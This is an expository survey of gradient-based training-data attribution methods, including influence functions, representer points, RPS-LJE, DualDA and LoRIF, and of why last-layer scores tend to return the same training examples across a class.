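For a test photograph of a deer, C's similarity might be 0.9, because C is really a deer too, and its score would then be −0.81. C, the strongest proponent of both antelopes, is therefore a strong opponent of the deer. With two classes, the class-level lists can thus be nearly identical except that the signs are reversed.

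### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the test residual has a direction as well as a size and a sign, so it can affect the order of the training examples. The training photograph of a zebra from earlier has the residual $(0.1,\,0.3,\,-0.4)$ for deer, antelope and zebra. Suppose the network gives one test antelope the probabilities $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and another $(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.7)$. The residual factor is −0.21 for the first, which the network misclassifies as a deer, and −0.51 for the second, which it misclassifies as a zebra. If the similarities are equal, the zebra photograph is a stronger opponent of the second antelope.

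This shows only which wrong class was involved in the error. Every antelope image with the same three probabilities gets the same residual factor, whatever else is in the picture. The residuals of two test inputs with the same label are also never more than 60 degrees apart, because each residual has one negative entry, for the label, and positive entries that add up to the same magnitude.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, calculate the residual factor for two examples that the network fits equally well. Suppose it gives each label the probability $p$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other $d-1$ classes. The factor is then

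$$\frac{d\,(1-p)^2}{d-1}\;\text{ for the same label},\qquad -\frac{d\,(1-p)^2}{(d-1)^2}\;\text{ for different labels}.$$

With ten classes, the same-label factor is nine times as large as the different-label factor. Training examples from the test input's own class therefore tend to have the strongest scores, even before we consider similarity. Nguyen and colleagues write that the score for two examples of the same class remains large as the model becomes more confident. In their formula, though, both factors shrink with $(1-p)^2$, and only their ratio stays constant.

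They also measured gradient dot products between pairs of correctly labelled film reviews from the IMDB dataset. Scores were nearly always positive for two reviews of the same class. For reviews of different classes, scores peaked sharply at zero and were positive about as often as negative. The residual factor cannot explain that peak, because with two classes the formulas above give it the same size for same-class and different-class pairs. If the scores come from the last layer, the representations of positive and negative reviews must have been close to perpendicular.

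Nguyen and colleagues used the class pattern to find wrong labels. They averaged an example's scores over the clean reference examples in each class and kept the lowest average. This improved error detection for the gradient dot product, influence functions and TracIn.

### What the inverse Hessian changes

Influence functions in the last layer keep the residuals but measure similarity differently. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang write the influence as a product of the two residuals and $f_i^{\top}H^{-1}f_t$, where the representations are the inputs. This similarity can be negative even when no representation has a negative entry. That is why some correctly labelled 7s could harm the prediction for another 7 in their experiment.

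The inverse Hessian can also make the rankings depend more on the individual test image. Suppose two test photographs of antelopes have the representations $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$, and training photograph A has $(1,\,0.1)$. The plain dot products are 1.01 and 0.99, so A looks almost equally relevant to both. If the curvature of the loss is 1 in the first direction, which the antelopes share, and 0.01 in the second, then $f_A^{\top}H^{-1}f_t$ is 2 for the first test photograph and 0 for the other.

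The residuals can still outweigh better similarity. If C has the representation $(0.3,\,0)$, its score is 0.27 for both antelopes, while A's is at most 0.02. Better similarity makes it harder for C to rank first, but the condition for ranking first is the same as before.

Removing the training residual would make the lists more specific to each test example, but it would make the scores less accurate. Koh and Liang left it out for a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, and the formula then assigned high influence to many training images whose actual influence was close to zero. A method that estimates sensitivity needs the residual, even though the residual lets a few examples dominate.

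### Generalized representers

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, showed in 2023 that the same split runs through most gradient-based methods. They consider scores of the form

$$\phi(z_i,x_t)=\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x_t).$$

Each training example has a global importance $\alpha_i$, which is the same for every test input. The local importance $K$ is a kernel, a measure of similarity that behaves like a dot product. In the worked example, $\alpha_i$ is the residual and $K$ is the similarity. For simplicity, Tsai and colleagues consider models with a single output and explain that output instead of the loss, so the score does not include the test residual.

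| Method | Global importance | Local importance |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Slope of the refitted model's loss with respect to its output | Dot product of last-layer representations |
| TracIn, at each checkpoint | Slope of the loss with respect to the output | Dot product of the output's gradients |
| Influence functions | Slope of the loss with respect to the output | The same dot product, weighted by the inverse Hessian |

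They derive this form from five axioms. One requires that a training example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other prediction. Others require that if one example has no effect on a second, the second has no effect on the first, and that scores change continuously with the test input. A score satisfies all five axioms exactly when it is the product of a global importance and a kernel.

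The theorem does not require $\alpha_i$ to be a residual. If every $\alpha_i$ is 1, the score is pure similarity and still satisfies the five axioms. The residual comes from a sixth requirement, that the scores of all training examples add up to the model's output. Tsai and colleagues approximately satisfy this requirement by fitting a kernel model to the original model with a penalty, and in the solution $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the slope of the fitting loss.

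That solution is not unique. With 10,000 training examples and a 64-dimensional representation, infinitely many sets of $\alpha_i$ produce exactly the same outputs for every input. Tsai and colleagues prefer the set based on the slope because it shows how sensitive the loss is to each prediction. This choice is sensible, but the model does not determine it, and another choice could rank different examples highest.

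They propose a method called tracking, which adds up each example's slopes over the whole of training. This can even out the global importances. Suppose the residual of photograph A was 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 at five stages of training, while that of C was 0.5 and then stayed at 0.9. The sums are 0.86 for A and 4.1 for C, so the ratio of C to A falls from 90 at the last stage to about 5 over all five. C would still come first for both test photographs, but it would fall behind A for test 1 if its similarity to test 1 were 0.2 instead of 0.3.

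Tsai and colleagues compared three kinds of global importance using the same kernel. For each of ten test inputs per network, they removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those with the most negative scores, and measured how much the prediction score rose. The table shows the average rise, in units of the prediction score. All four tasks had two classes with about 6,000 training examples each.

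| Global importance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in the fitted kernel model | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
| Slope at the end of training | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Slopes added up over training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Tracking performed best in all four tasks, which suggests that the final residuals poorly reflect what an example contributed. But the test does not establish whether the lists were specific to each test input. Removing the most influential examples of the opposite class would raise the prediction score of almost any test input, so a list that reflected only the input's class could also do well.

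### The same three photographs for every car

Scores computed from a network's last layer can rank the same training examples highest for different test examples of a class. In 2021, Sui, Wu and Sanner showed this in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, where they applied representer points to a ResNet that distinguished cars from horses in CIFAR-10. For four test photographs of cars, the method returned training photographs 1499, 3291 and 3749, in that order every time.

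Their explanation is a version of the factorisation. The contribution of a training example to the class scores is

$$\alpha_i f_i^{\top}f_t=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\nabla_W L(z_i;W)\,f_t.$$

Sui and colleagues call the part before $f_t$ the dominant term because it suppresses the small differences between test representations of the same class. In a plot for one class, the size of this term closely followed the ranking of the training examples, but they give no correlation coefficient. The name is slightly misleading, since a large term does no harm if it is equally large for all training examples.

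Other lists from the same network show the sign reversal that the two-class formula predicts. Test photographs 35 and 912 shared all four inhibitory examples, in the same order, and three of their four excitatory examples. For photograph 1110, which presumably shows a horse, two of those inhibitory examples became excitatory, while examples 1499 and 3291 became inhibitory.

A second weakness of the method comes from the penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ that Yeh and colleagues add when they refit the last layer. The top three examples for a single car changed with $\lambda$.

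| Weight $\lambda$ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

This is less surprising given that the targets in refitting are the original network's probabilities, so the residual is the gap between the refitted probabilities and the original ones. A heavier penalty changes that gap, and the photographs with the largest gap need not be those that the original network fitted worst. The refitted outputs don't help us choose $\lambda$, because their correlation with the original network's outputs was 0.999 for every value tested from 0.00001 to 0.1. Changing $\lambda$ also doesn't make the lists specific to each car. In a test of values from 0.001 to 10, the top photograph varied with $\lambda$ but was always the same for all four cars.

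### Local Jacobian expansion

Sui and colleagues propose a correction, RPS-LJE, that avoids the penalty. They take one small step of gradient ascent from the trained weights $W$ to nearby weights $W^*$, where the training loss is slightly higher. At $W$ the average gradient is close to zero. A linear approximation of the gradient around $W^*$, with the Hessian $H^*$ at that point, therefore gives

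$$0\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i;W^*)+H^*(W-W^*).$$

Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the test representation splits the class scores into one part per training example:

$$Wf_t\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[W^*f_t-\big((H^*)^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;W^*)\big)f_t\Big].$$

Sui and colleagues then rewrite each part as a weight times $f_i^{\top}f_t$, but this form already shows how the ranking arises. The term $W^*f_t$ is the same for every training example, so it can't affect the order. The rest is the last-layer influence function for the class score, with the gradients and the Hessian taken at $W^*$ instead of $W$. The gradient still contains the training residual, so if the lists become more specific to each test example, the inverse Hessian must be responsible. Sui and colleagues also credit the inverse Hessian with reducing the weight of badly predicted examples.

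The results fit this reading. For the four cars, RPS-LJE filled 12 places with 11 different photographs, where representer points had used only three. Its lists barely changed with the size of the ascent step and were almost the same as those from ordinary influence functions. For test photograph 35, the two methods agreed on three of the four positive examples and all four negative ones. The median correlation between their scores for the top examples was above 0.999 on this network. On CIFAR-10, then, the correction mostly turns representer points back into influence functions, which had not produced identical lists.

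### How strong is the evidence for the correction?

Sui and colleagues tested how well RPS-LJE finds mislabelled data. They flipped 20 to 30% of the labels, ranked the training examples by how much each contributed to its own prediction, and checked the list from the top. After checking 40% of the car and horse examples, they had found about 60 more wrong labels with RPS-LJE than with representer points, a gain of 3%. For IMDB reviews, the gain was about 35 labels, or 1%.

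These gains are small, and like other results based on self-influence, they don't show whether each instance gets its own list. An example's gradient dot product with itself is $\lVert r_i\rVert^2\lVert f_i\rVert^2$, so the uneven residuals that spoil an explanation help in finding wrong labels. If all representations had equal length, C's score for itself would be 8,100 times A's. Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to only the last layer and found over 80% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 by checking a fifth of the data. A method can therefore be very good at finding wrong labels and still return the same list for every car.

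The evidence for individual lists is qualitative. It consists of the four cars and a few other photographs, reviews and credit applications, plus a plot in which the dominant term no longer determines the ranking. Sui and colleagues judge the RPS-LJE lists more coherent, but some of their reasons are weak. For one positive film review, they point out that it and the three training reviews all begin with "This". For another, the top training review is labelled positive but begins by saying how bad the film is.

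The researchers also made the problem easier in the text experiment. Before producing the lists for reviews and credit applications, they excluded every training example that the model had misclassified, as Garima and colleagues had done, which removed cases like C. Representer points still returned the same three reviews for two different positive test reviews, so misclassified examples cannot fully explain the repetition.

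Later measurements cast doubt on the inverse Hessian as a reliable fix. *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) defines a method's coverage as the number of different training examples it returns, divided by the total number of places in its lists. By this measure, representer points scored 25% on Sui's four cars and RPS-LJE scored 92%, though four photographs are far too few for a reliable figure. On four image datasets with many more test inputs, representer points, TracIn and influence functions had coverage of only 10 to 50% when all three used the last layer. Test images that the network assigned to the same class often received similar lists.

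Sarvmaili and colleagues also added slight noise to training images and used the noisy images as test inputs. The three methods returned the original image at most 10% of the time. Sui and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on three film reviews, replacing one word with a synonym, and both influence functions and RPS-LJE ranked the original first all three times. Three successes are weak evidence against the larger experiment, but the difference between images and text could also help explain the conflicting results.

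Wu worked on both papers, but the later one leaves RPS-LJE out of its experiments. It claims, without supporting measurements, that such variants do not fundamentally improve on the performance of the classic methods. The large experiment did include last-layer influence functions, which RPS-LJE closely matched on the cars and horses, so there is some reason to expect that RPS-LJE would also have selected the same training examples repeatedly.

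## Do only a few training examples matter to the last layer?

Sui and colleagues still found repeated lists after excluding misclassified training examples, so badly fitted examples do not explain all the repetition. Another explanation comes from Amin and Khanna, who argue that a fully trained last layer behaves like a support vector machine, so a few training examples near the decision boundary carry almost all the weight even when the network classifies every training example correctly.

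### From zero training error to a maximum margin

The poster for *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs* treats training as two steps, in which the earlier layers learn a representation and the last layer then learns a linear classifier on top of it. If the network makes no errors on its training data, the last layer has found a flat boundary with each class on its own side, so the representations are linearly separable.

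Many flat boundaries can usually separate the same data. A support vector machine picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. With two classes, labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a boundary through the origin, it solves

$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^{\top}f_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Only training examples that meet the constraint exactly can be support vectors. The solution is a weighted sum $\hat w=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i f_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example further from the boundary, so we could delete all of those examples and get the same boundary.

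Ordinary training has no explicit instruction to maximise the margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent does so anyway for logistic regression on separable data, provided there is no penalty on the weights. Once every example is on the right side, larger weights make every prediction more confident and so reduce the loss further. The weights therefore grow forever, and after $t$ steps they are

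$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term eventually dwarfs the second, so the direction of $w(t)$ approaches that of the maximum-margin solution.

The residuals explain why. A training example's score gap is the amount by which its labelled class outscores the other class. The size of its residual is $1/(1+e^{\text{gap}})$, which is about 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. If two examples with these gaps have equally long representations, the one with the smaller gap affects the weights almost 150 times as much, although the network classifies both with more than 99% confidence. As the weights grow, so do the gaps and the ratios between residuals, until only the examples nearest the boundary still have a noticeable effect on its direction.

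A last-layer gradient score multiplies similarity by these same residuals. Amin and Khanna conclude that such scores mark only a few training examples as important for a prediction, and possibly the same few for every prediction. At the extreme, they write, the scores could credit a single mislabelled example with all the correct predictions of a class.

### How quickly do the support vectors take over?

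We can also use the formula for $w(t)$ to estimate how long this takes. Let $c_i=y_i\,\hat w^{\top}f_i$, which is 1 for a support vector and 2 for an example twice as far from the maximum-margin boundary. The score gap grows roughly as $c_i\log t$, so the residual shrinks as $t^{-c_i}$. The table shows the ratio of a support vector's residual to that of a more distant example, ignoring constant factors.

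| Distance from the boundary, relative to a support vector | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

An example twice as far from the decision boundary as the support vectors soon stops mattering. But if it is only 10% further away, its weight is still within a factor of four of theirs after a million steps, and a difference in similarity can easily make up for that. The number of examples that dominate the scores therefore depends on how many lie just beyond the support vectors, which the theorem does not determine.

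The boundary also settles slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance between the direction of the weights and the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Going from 1,000 steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Larger steps don't help much, since *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same logarithmic rate for constant step sizes well beyond the usual limit. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), dividing each step by the size of the gradient brings the rate to about $\log t/\sqrt t$, which is much faster, but people don't normally train classifiers this way.

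Other common training choices change the boundary that training approaches. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different bias, and that a fixed penalty on the weights generally leads to a boundary other than the maximum-margin one. With such a penalty, the weights stop growing at some finite size, and the ratios between residuals stop growing with them.

Representer points require a penalty. A very light penalty brings the solution close to the maximum margin, but a heavy one doesn't necessarily. Sui's four cars shared the same top photograph even at the heaviest penalty. A maximum margin doesn't easily explain that, so something else must contribute to the repetition.

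The proof also assumes fixed inputs, but in a deep network the last layer's input is a representation that keeps changing during training. Researchers have extended the theory to some deep networks, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Support Vectors* that this work relies on strong assumptions, including gradients computed over the whole dataset at each step, no data augmentation and no residual connections. Most of the image classifiers in attribution studies are ResNets, which have residual connections and are usually trained on small batches.

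### What the sparse representer theorem adds

Amin and Khanna support their argument with a sparse representer theorem, which they state only informally in their poster. Under this theorem, if a network is trained to zero error with stochastic gradient descent, its prediction for any test input is a weighted sum of the input's last-layer similarities to the training examples. Fewer than $d$ of the weights are nonzero, where $d$ is the length of the representation.

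The informal version of the theorem leaves out details that determine how much it establishes. Linear algebra alone gives nearly the same bound. If a vector in a $d$-dimensional space is a weighted sum of training representations, we can always rewrite it as a weighted sum of at most $d$ of them, whether or not the classifier has a large margin. A sparse set of weights therefore exists for almost any last layer. To explain why influence functions or representer points return the same examples, the theorem would have to apply to the weights these methods use.

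Those weights are residuals, and with the logarithmic loss a residual is never exactly zero. Soudry and colleagues prove that no finite weights minimise the loss on separable data, so every training example continues to affect the boundary, however weakly. The scores can therefore be at most nearly sparse. This is also a problem for influence functions, because their derivation assumes that finite weights minimise the loss.

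Fewer than $d$ non-zero weights can still be many. A ResNet-50 has a representation of length $d = 2{,}048$, so on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the bound would allow up to 2,047 non-zero weights. That is only 4% of the dataset, but far more than the three photographs that Sui and colleagues saw for every car.

When the representation has more dimensions than there are training examples, the bound allows every example to count. An example is a classifier fitted to a thousand labelled sentences using 4,096-dimensional representations from a language model. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2021) study this regime in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*. In linear classification problems with enough dimensions, all the training examples can become support vectors, and the classifier can still generalise well. They broaden the known conditions under which all the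 examples become support vectors and prove a nearly matching limit on when this occurs.

Lee and colleagues expect something similar in deep networks. They argue, without measuring it, that when data are scarce and the space has many dimensions, most examples lie close to the decision boundary and would serve as support vectors. Their adaptation of the support vector conditions to deep networks leaves out complementary slackness, the rule that gives zero weight to every example beyond the margin, because enforcing it would take too much computation. They find that the examples they select are more uncertain than other training data, which suggests that they lie near the boundary, but this does not establish how few of them the classifier needs.

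Proliferation could also occur in fewer dimensions if the representations of a class converge towards a single point late in training, as in neural collapse. Every member of the class would then be about equally far from the boundary, and the lists would repeat even though no small group of examples dominated.

### Memorisation in the last layer and in the whole network

Amin and Khanna also ask whether the effect exists in practical networks, which may have some training errors and be trained with other optimisers. They report that almost all training examples have memorisation scores near zero when only the last layer is retrained, but that the scores are reasonably spread out when the whole network is retrained.

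The memorisation score comes from earlier work by Feldman. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it as the change in the chance that a model gives a training example its own label when that example joins the training set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid z_i\text{ in training}]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid z_i\text{ left out}].$$

Here $h$ is the trained classifier, and the probability is over the randomness of training. Suppose a photograph of a deer is labeled antelope. If 95% of models trained with the photograph classify it as an antelope and 5% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.90. A typical antelope photograph scores near zero, because a model trained without it can still predict its label from the other antelope photographs.

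Leaving out each of 50,000 images often enough for a reliable estimate would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not, so every network contributed to every estimate. More than a third of the images (18,099) had scores above 0.25. Images with scores close to 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

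Feldman and Zhang then tried a shortcut that cut training time by a factor of 720. They trained one ResNet-50 on all the images, kept its representations fixed, and trained only a new last layer on each subset. The number of images with scores above 0.25 fell to 38. This agrees with Amin and Khanna's observation, but Feldman and Zhang explain it differently. They conclude that most of the memorisation happens in the representation, where a memorised image lies close to other images with the same label. A new last layer can therefore label it correctly without having trained on it.

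The accuracy figures support their interpretation. The new last layers, trained on only 70% of the images, reached 75.8% on the test set, close to the original network's 75.9%. Complete networks trained on the same share of the data reached 72.3%. The new last layers used fixed representations from a network trained on every image, so withholding an image from the last layer removed only part of its influence.

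Low memorisation scores therefore cannot show that the last layer depends on a few support vectors. In a support vector machine, deleting an example beyond the margin has no effect, which would produce many scores of zero. A tightly clustered class would produce them too, because any one member is replaceable. Even a support vector can have a score of zero, because deleting it may shift the boundary slightly without changing the label the classifier gives it, and the score only measures changes of label.

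Two experiments could help separate the explanations. One would count the examples that determine the boundary and check whether they are the same few that have high last-layer scores. The other would repeat the last-layer test with representations from networks that had never trained on the withheld image. If most scores stayed near zero, the last layer would be a more likely cause.

Feldman and Zhang's results for the whole network are more informative about class-level rankings. They looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. Of those test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one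 training image. The two images in most pairs looked alike, and in the strongest pairs they were often near-duplicates. When Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points.

For these test images, at least, the effect of removing data is specific to the instance, so a list that is the same for the whole class misses it. Retraining only the last layer largely missed it too. This produced 457 pairs with an effect of at least 15 points, with no requirement on memorisation, and most of the pairs showed no visual similarity.

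### A short list can still vary

If Amin and Khanna are right and only 40 training photographs of antelopes have any weight in the last layer, there are still 59,280 possible ordered lists of three. If the 40 weights were equal, the order would depend entirely on each photograph's similarity to the test image, and two test images of antelopes could have completely different lists. Sparsity limits which photographs can appear in the lists, but the lists repeat only if the weights of those photographs are also very uneven or the test images have nearly the same representation.

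The maximum-margin theory allows uneven weights. Soudry and colleagues show that, when the support vectors span the data, their residuals settle into the same proportions as the weights $\alpha_i$ of the support vector machine. These weights can differ greatly. For example, if the boundary has a free intercept, the weights on its two sides add up to the same total, so a single support vector labelled antelope that faces ten labelled deer carries as much weight as all ten together. It would top the list for most antelopes, which is the extreme case that Amin and Khanna describe. With ten support vectors on each side, no single one is guaranteed to carry that much weight.

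*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) shows that the order of training examples can vary. It scores each example by multiplying a fixed weight from a support vector machine by the example's similarity to the test image. For one handwritten 2, three of the five highest-scoring training images shared its rounded top. When the researchers erased the top from the test image, the scores of those three fell by an average of 67%. The other two fell by an average of 51% and moved up to second and third place. The weights had not changed, so similarity alone reordered the list. This is only one deliberately altered digit, but it shows that sparse weights don't imply a fixed order.

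### DualDA makes the last layer sparse on purpose

Yolcu and colleagues see an advantage in what Amin and Khanna consider a flaw, because a user can inspect a few influential training images but not thousands with similar scores. In a 2025 revision, they call their method DualDA and add a second step that marks the relevant pixels. They call the combination DualXDA.

DualDA replaces the last layer of a trained network with a support vector machine that covers all the classes at once. It fits this machine to the representations of the training examples by minimising

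$$\frac12\lVert W\rVert^2+\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short of a lead of 1 over the strongest competing class. An example with a larger lead adds nothing to the loss, so its weight is exactly zero, which the logarithmic loss never allows. Solving the problem gives each training example a weight $\lambda_{ic}$ for each class $c$, and its score for a test input is

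$$\lambda_{ic}\,f_i^{\top}f_t.$$

The nonzero weights are positive for examples of class $c$ and negative for the others. The scores add up to the support vector machine's output, which approximates the network's. DualDA therefore has the same form as representer points but uses a different loss in the refitted layer.

The constant $\kappa$ controls the sparsity. Raising it penalizes shortfalls more heavily and leaves fewer examples with any weight. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, 0.1% of the training images accounted for all of the attribution at $\kappa=0.1$.

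A low $\kappa$ also makes the weights more even. Every example that falls clearly short of the required lead and has a single strongest competitor gets the same weight $\kappa$ for its own class, so only the dot product of the representations determines how these examples rank. Yolcu and colleagues prove that the DualDA score of such an example is also its exact sensitivity score for the support vector machine, which is the rate at which the class score changes as the example loses weight in training. Because the weights are equal, a sensitivity-based method produces an instance-level ranking of these examples in the last layer. The proof excludes examples exactly on the margin, which make up most of the support vectors when $\kappa$ is high.

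Yolcu and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AwA2, using 2,000 test images for each. The table gives DualDA's average rank over seven kinds of test, including finding wrong labels and predicting the results of retraining. It also compares how long DualDA and the fastest version of influence functions take to run, counting DualDA's preparation time.

| Dataset | Average rank among nine methods | Speed relative to influence functions |
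|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4th | 175 times faster |
| CIFAR-10 | 2nd | 383 times faster |
| AwA2 | 1st | 520 times faster |

After preparation, DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image. It is fast because it stores only the representations of the support vectors and computes one inner product for each.

The quality results depend partly on tuning $\kappa$. The best value varied between tests, and Yolcu and colleagues choose it separately for each test when counting how often DualDA ranked in the top three. High sparsity helped select a small training set that preserved the network's performance. Low sparsity was better for finding training images from which the network had learned a misleading shortcut, probably because many such images then remained among the support vectors.

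Yolcu and colleagues also tested whether the methods pick up detail within a class. They merged unrelated animals into larger classes, trained a network on these, and checked whether the top-ranked training image showed the same animal as the test image. DualDA with low sparsity came second, though no method scored above 0.8. This fits the idea that similarity affects the ranking more when the weights are more even, and it somewhat supports Amin and Khanna's concern. Yolcu and colleagues themselves warn that too few support vectors may not capture everything the model does.

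### How concentrated are the scores in practice?

The same study measured how much of each method's total attribution on AwA2 came from its highest-scoring training images. The scores from last-layer influence functions were among the most widely spread, while those from the gradient dot product, which used all the layers, were much more concentrated. This suggests that the last layer is not the main source of concentration.

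This is evidence against a simple version of the support vector effect, but the influence scores came from an iterative approximation that did poorly even at returning training images of the predicted class. Noise could have spread the scores across the dataset and hidden a smaller group of important examples.

A second experiment tests more directly whether a few examples are enough. Yolcu and colleagues took the refitted last layer from representer points, kept the largest weights for as many training examples as DualDA used for each class, and set the rest to zero. They then compared the result with the original network. Agreement dropped rapidly as they removed more examples. On MNIST and AwA2, it was already low when they removed the fewest, while the decline on CIFAR-10 was less severe.

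DualDA stayed close to the original network with the same number of examples because their weights had been fitted to work without the rest. The number of training examples that matter therefore depends on the method, even for nearly the same classifier. A small group is enough in DualDA, but in representer points the many small weights add up to a substantial part of the output, even if none of those examples ever appears at the top of a list.

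## Why do these methods stop at the last layer, and do earlier layers do better?

Researchers often compute influence scores in the last layer only, because gradients for a whole network take too much storage and time. In language classifiers, earlier layers have usually given better scores, but researchers disagree about which layers to use and why the last one does badly.

### What each method costs

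Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly on a training set of 50,000 images would take 50,001 training runs. The gradient dot product needs no retraining, but it needs the loss gradient of every training image, and each gradient has one entry per network parameter. For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of a ResNet-18, that is 44 MB per image in 32-bit numbers and 2.2 TB in all. Recomputing the gradients for each new question avoids storing them, but each question then takes about as much computation as another pass through the training data.

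TracIn repeats this work at every checkpoint. Ten checkpoints take up only 440 MB, but the gradients at all ten would fill 22 TB. Influence functions also need the inverse Hessian, which would take up 484 TB if stored in full. Iterative solvers avoid storing it, but they require many more gradient computations for each test image.

| Stored for each training image | Numbers per image | Total for 50,000 images |
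|---|---|---|
| Full loss gradient | 11,000,000 | 2.2 TB |
| Gradient compressed to 1,024 numbers | 1,024 | 205 MB |
| Representation and residual | 522 | 104 MB |
| Representation | 512 | 102 MB |
| Class probabilities | 10 | 2 MB |

The last layer's gradient takes little compute because it is the product of a residual and a representation. With ten classes the gradient has 5,120 entries, but they are all determined by the 522 numbers in the third row, which the network produces just by classifying the image. DualDA is fast for the same reason. The last layer's Hessian, at about 105 MB, is also small enough to invert exactly.

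Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, timed several methods on a small text classifier with 50,000 training examples and ten test examples. At the speeds they report, TracIn takes about three minutes in the last layer and seven in the first, which has 3.2 million parameters. Influence functions take two minutes in the last layer but 63 hours in the second, even though it has only 6,400 parameters. The Hessian is therefore a bigger obstacle for influence functions than the gradients are.

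### What the shortcuts leave out

A score computed from only the last layer uses 5,120 of the 11 million parameters, or 0.05%. It leaves out any effect a training example had on the representation, where Feldman and Zhang found most of the memorisation.

Random projection keeps all the layers but multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce its number of coordinates. The dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length one, the typical error after projection to $D$ coordinates is $1/\sqrt D$, or about 0.03 for 1,024 coordinates. Large similarities can still be detected, but differences smaller than the error are lost, and these may determine much of the ranking.

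Structured approximations simplify the Hessian. Let $a$ be the input to a linear layer and $\delta$ the slope of the loss with respect to its output. The popular method K-FAC makes the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aa^{\top})\otimes(\delta\delta^{\top})\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}],$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this replaces 69 billion numbers with about half a million. It discards any connection between the inputs to a layer and the errors that come back to it. It also ignores curvature that involves two layers at once. EK-FAC, a refinement, re-estimates how much the loss curves along each of K-FAC's directions but keeps the directions themselves. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit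 Gradient Projection*, point out that these need not be the directions in which the training gradients vary most.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

*LoRIF* projects each layer's gradient to a small matrix, then stores an approximation of that matrix as a product of thinner matrices. In the most compact version, these are two vectors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses the same format to trace unsafe behaviour to training data, stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

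The table shows results from *LoRIF* for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 233,000 sequences. The times are for 487 test sequences and exclude preparing the training data. The last column is the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining on subsets of the data.

| Method | Storage | Time | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
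| EK-FAC influence functions | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF, large version | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.34 |
| LoGRA (projected gradients with curvature) | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, small version | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | 0.14 |
| Projected gradient dot product | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.06 |
| Representation similarity | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s | 0.01 |

EK-FAC is slow because it recomputes the training gradients. LoGRA stores them, but spends 96% of its time loading them from disk. The dot product uses as much storage as LoGRA but scores far lower, so the curvature correction is worthwhile in this test. Representation similarity uses by far the fewest resources but barely predicts the results of retraining here.

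Experiments with *LoRIF* go up to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The most accurate version needs 1.3 TiB of storage and answers 1,000 questions in 14 minutes. *LoRIF* still has to compute a gradient for every training example beforehand, and nobody has validated it on a full pretraining dataset.

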